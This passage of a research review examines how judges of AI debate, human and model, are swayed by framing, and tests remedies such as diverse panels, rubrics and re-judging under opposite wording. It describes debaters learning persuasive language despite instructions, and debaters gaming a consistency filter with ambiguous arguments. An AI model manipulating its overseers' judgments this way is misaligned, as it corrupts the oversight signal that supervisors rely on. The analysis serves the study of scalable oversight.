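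A shared mistake can also survive a vote. In half of the groups, most members started with a false general belief about the topic. Debate weakened that belief, but most of these groups still reached the wrong answer. Confidence-weighted voting was right in 44.4 per cent of them after the debate, up from 19.4 per cent before it, compared with 86.1 per cent of the other groups after debate.

Weighting by confidence works only if confident judges tend to be correct. Here, people who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 61.3 per cent for everyone. But confidence was not associated with accuracy in the mystery debates of Liu and colleagues, and in Carro and colleagues' consultancies, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while accuracy fell slightly. If a debater learned to make mistaken judges feel certain, confidence weighting would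 give those judges more weight.

Letting the jurors discuss the debate with each other made no difference to their accuracy. In a separate experiment, small groups talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes, and their members' accuracy went from 63.0 to 62.2 per cent.

### Panels of models

Model judges are cheap enough to use in large numbers, but Carro and colleagues found no benefit from enlarging a panel from three judges to seven. They told each judge to start from a true or a false belief about the topic, and set up each panel so that one belief had a majority of one. Half the panels therefore started with most judges holding the false belief, which partly explains why many accuracy figures are near 50 per cent.

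Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. The loss came from panels that started with a correct majority, whose accuracy fell from 92.6 to 81.9 per cent. Discussion without forced consensus helped in only one arrangement, a panel of seven judges drawn from different models and given different personas, which raised accuracy from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. With seven copies of one model, accuracy went from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent, a change that could be due to chance.

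In the panels of seven copies, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5 per cent of the time and a wrong one 8.6 per cent of the time. In the diverse panels, they gave up a correct answer 11.1 per cent of the time and a wrong one 27.8 per cent of the time. Diversity seems to have made judges less likely to follow a mistaken majority, although the experiment can't show whether the different models or the different personas were responsible.

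Using models from different companies may not make a panel diverse enough. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, k judges carry as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent ones. With nine judges and a φ of 0.39, the answer is 2.2. Adding similar judges without limit would raise it only to about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time and its best member 71.8, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94. The three pairs with the most similar errors all came from different developers.

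Kohli estimated that samples of ten people were worth four to six independent votes. That favours human juries, but the scoring counted the most common human answer as correct. It would therefore have missed any error that most people share, and a framing effect can be such an error.

More capable judges may share even more of their mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to pick the better of two responses. On one set of 400 pairs, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but together they were worth only 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would.

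Adding five weaker open models to six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three strongest judges. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3 per cent against 68.0. A developer therefore can't assume that the most independent panel is the most accurate. In *SLMJury* (2026), which used small models, the best jury of three beat the best single judge by only 0.06 points, and discussion between judges lowered accuracy.

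None of these panels read deliberately slanted text. Errors caused by a loaded phrase might be less similar, or more similar if the phrase works on every model. A developer would have to measure that separately.

### Criteria chosen before the debate

Liu and colleagues suggest having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before giving a verdict. Guthrie and colleagues had proposed checklists for courtroom judges for similar reasons. Liu and colleagues did not test their suggestion. Participants who relied on physical evidence did better, but that result came mainly from one story, so it is not a test of the suggestion either.

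The closest controlled test concerns model judges outside debate. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had models compare every pair twice, reversing the order the second time. When one model had written all six answers, making them similar in quality, even Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts on 25 per cent of pairs. The researchers suspected that judges were changing their criteria from one pair to the next, so they had a judge write one rubric for each question and apply it to every pair.

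The rubric reduced inconsistency between the two orders by 16.1 per cent, and the number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a coherent ranking fell by 11.0 per cent. These are proportional reductions, so a judge that was inconsistent on 25 per cent of pairs would still be inconsistent on about 21 per cent. The test measured consistency rather than accuracy, and no debater was trying to get around the rubric.

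Still, fixing the criteria early addresses a real weakness in debate, because much of framing consists of persuading the judge to care about one consideration more than another. Before reading either account of the deleted files, a judge could write down four questions:

- Did the agent's instructions cover the folder?
- What did the agent check before deleting anything?
- Could it have reached the engineer without making the outage much longer?
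- How likely was a permanent loss, given what the agent knew?

Each debater would then have to address the facts it would rather leave out. The last question also guards against hindsight, since it is about the risk at the time and not the three lost files. But the list gives no weights, so a judge who answers all four questions can still be swayed by the more appealing account when combining the answers.

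A checklist also has to change what the judge does, and some judges could fill one in without checking anything. Elasky and colleagues compared verdicts after one-sided advocacy with verdicts after a full debate. For Qwen3.5-35B, debate reduced errors by 7.4 points, and fewer of the remaining errors came from shortcuts. For gpt-oss-20B, 92 per cent of verdicts were the same in both conditions, and Elasky and colleagues concluded that this judge treated the critic as another voice to defer to. For such a judge, "recalculate the disputed step and show the result" would probably be a better instruction than "consider whether the criticism is sound", though they tested neither.

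### Warnings and training

Warning the judge is easy, but related experiments give little reason to rely on it. Telling jurors to disregard evidence did not fully remove its effect, and telling investors about an adviser's incentives did not significantly reduce their errors. The judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* was told to ignore persuasive language, yet debaters still learned to use it. When Hwang and colleagues told models to be objective, the models changed more of their decisions.

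None of those experiments included a warning about slant before a debate. Liu and colleagues deliberately left one out because raising the subject early might have led participants to look for bias. Even if a warning helped people spot slant, it might not make their verdicts more accurate, since participants who correctly named the slanted side reached the right verdict no more often than the rest.

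Training could give a judge more practice than a warning does. Feng and colleagues compared six models trained specifically as judges with the general models they came from. On the harder comparisons, five of the six gave 21 to 35 per cent fewer inconsistent verdicts when the order of the answers changed. The sixth gave 10 per cent more, which the researchers attribute to biases in its training data. These judges had learned from examples of preferred answers, not from slanted debates, so the results show that training can make a judge more consistent but not that it can teach one to resist framing.

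A developer could train the judge to resist slant by showing it pairs of debates that differ only in wording and rewarding it for giving the same verdict on both. The debaters would then have a reason to find slants that the pairs did not include, so the developer would need to keep collecting examples from their latest speeches and retraining the judge. For human judges, experience alone seems unlikely to be enough, since many of the professional judges tested by Guthrie and colleagues fell for a misleading statistic.

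### Asking again under the opposite framing

A developer can test each verdict for the effect of slanted wording instead of trying to make the judge immune to it. The judge would see two versions of the debate, one describing the facts in words that favour one side and the other in words that favour the opposing side, and the developer would keep the verdict only if it was the same both times. For example, if the judge finds an agent careless both when the debate says it "wiped out" a folder of old files and when the debate says it "cleared" the folder, the verdict did not depend on that choice of words.

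Hwang and colleagues' data suggest that such a filter would discard at least 40 per cent of verdicts when Llama 3.1 8B is the judge and the rewrites stress a different value, although many of those verdicts might have changed under a plain paraphrase too. The filter would discard a far smaller share in disputes that a clear rule decides.

Setting aside only the judge's near-ties would not work as well. In at least three quarters of the decisions that value-stressing rewrites reversed, the model's probability for each option moved by at least 15 percentage points. Some of those decisions would have looked fairly secure before the rewrite.

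Hwang and colleagues did not measure whether accuracy improved after discarding the reversed decisions. Kohli's results offer an indirect comparison, based on disagreement between judges rather than between wordings. The panel was right on 90.9 per cent of the questions on which all nine models agreed and on 63.1 per cent of the rest. The models were unanimous on only 32 per cent of the questions. Checking for reversals would also miss errors when a judge holds a false belief firmly enough to give the same verdict whatever the wording.

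The check works best when the two versions are equivalent descriptions, such as files saved and files lost. When they stress different facts, a changed verdict may be a reasonable response to a close case. Discarding changed verdicts removes a doubtful training signal, but also the disputes where a supervisor most needs help.

Debaters could also exploit the filter. If a discarded verdict brings neither reward nor penalty, a debater that expects to lose has an incentive to get the case thrown out. It could do so by writing ambiguous arguments that read differently after each rewrite. Sending unstable cases to a larger jury would reduce that incentive but require more resources.

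The test needs more judges when they are human, because each version must go to someone who has not seen the other. Feng and colleagues followed this rule with 20 graduate students on a sample of their questions. Different students judged the two orders of a pair, and their verdicts conflicted on 14.5 per cent of the easier pairs and 33.2 per cent of the harder ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures on the full set were 7.2 and 25.0 per cent. The comparison favours the model, because it judged both orders itself, while the human figures include ordinary disagreement between two people.

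### Replacing people with models, or models with people

If people are easily swayed, a developer might use a model as the judge instead. GPT-4o was not swayed by a sympathetic defendant, which supports that choice, but many decisions changed when cases were rewritten, which counts against it. Comparisons of human and model judges' accuracy have also had mixed results. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found human judges more accurate than model judges under every protocol they tested. In Carro and colleagues' debates, the larger models ended up much more accurate than people, but mostly because they already knew the facts. The debates improved people's accuracy more than the models'.

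Oversight is most useful on questions the judge could not have answered alone, so how much a judge learns from a debate matters more than its final score on familiar facts. In Carro and colleagues' study, human judges learned more than model judges, although GPT-5.2 also improved significantly. Current models may do better than the ones tested.

Debaters can also exploit a fixed model judge during training by trying millions of arguments on it and learning which ones work. Copies of the same model will share any weakness the debaters find. People differ from one another, so any one trick is less dependable against them. But people could not judge every debate in a long training run, and a model trained to predict their verdicts would also be fixed and might have weaknesses that the people it imitates do not.

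Carro and colleagues tested a compromise, a jury that mixed people and models, and found little benefit. Each person read a debate and then discussed it with two models. The people's accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, which was not statistically significant. The researchers had assigned each model one of the two answers to defend, so the models behaved more like extra advocates than fellow jurors. A mixed jury might do better if its models could choose which answer to support.

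### Facts that carry a tone

A judge trained to ignore tone may also learn to ignore facts that are naturally urgent or upsetting. "This patient will die within the hour" is alarming, but it is also the most important fact in a triage decision. Hwang and colleagues' VALIGN method, which instructs models to set urgency aside, still left them close to chance on medical triage. The instruction may not have caused this, since the models were small and the choices difficult, but a judge should not disregard urgency in triage, where urgency is what it has to assess.

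Some words both describe and evaluate. Saying that a nurse "neglected" a patient criticises the nurse, but it also reports that the patient needed care, that the nurse was supposed to provide it, and that the nurse did not. A judge that discounts the word as loaded may miss all three claims. It is safer for the judge to ask the debater to state the claims separately, then check each one.

Training data can make this problem worse if every pair of examples differs only in tone. The right response is then always to keep the verdict the same, so a judge could score perfectly by ignoring whatever differs between the two versions. The data therefore also need a matching set of pairs in which a relevant fact changes and the verdict should change with it. Chun and Elkins tested models in both ways and found them better at ignoring emotional pleas than at responding to changed facts.

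In the dispute over the deleted files, a well-trained judge would give no extra weight to the phrase "gone for good" but would still count the permanent loss of three files. It would also have to treat the outage as a fact about how much time the agent had, even though the prudence debater mentions it partly to create a sense of emergency.
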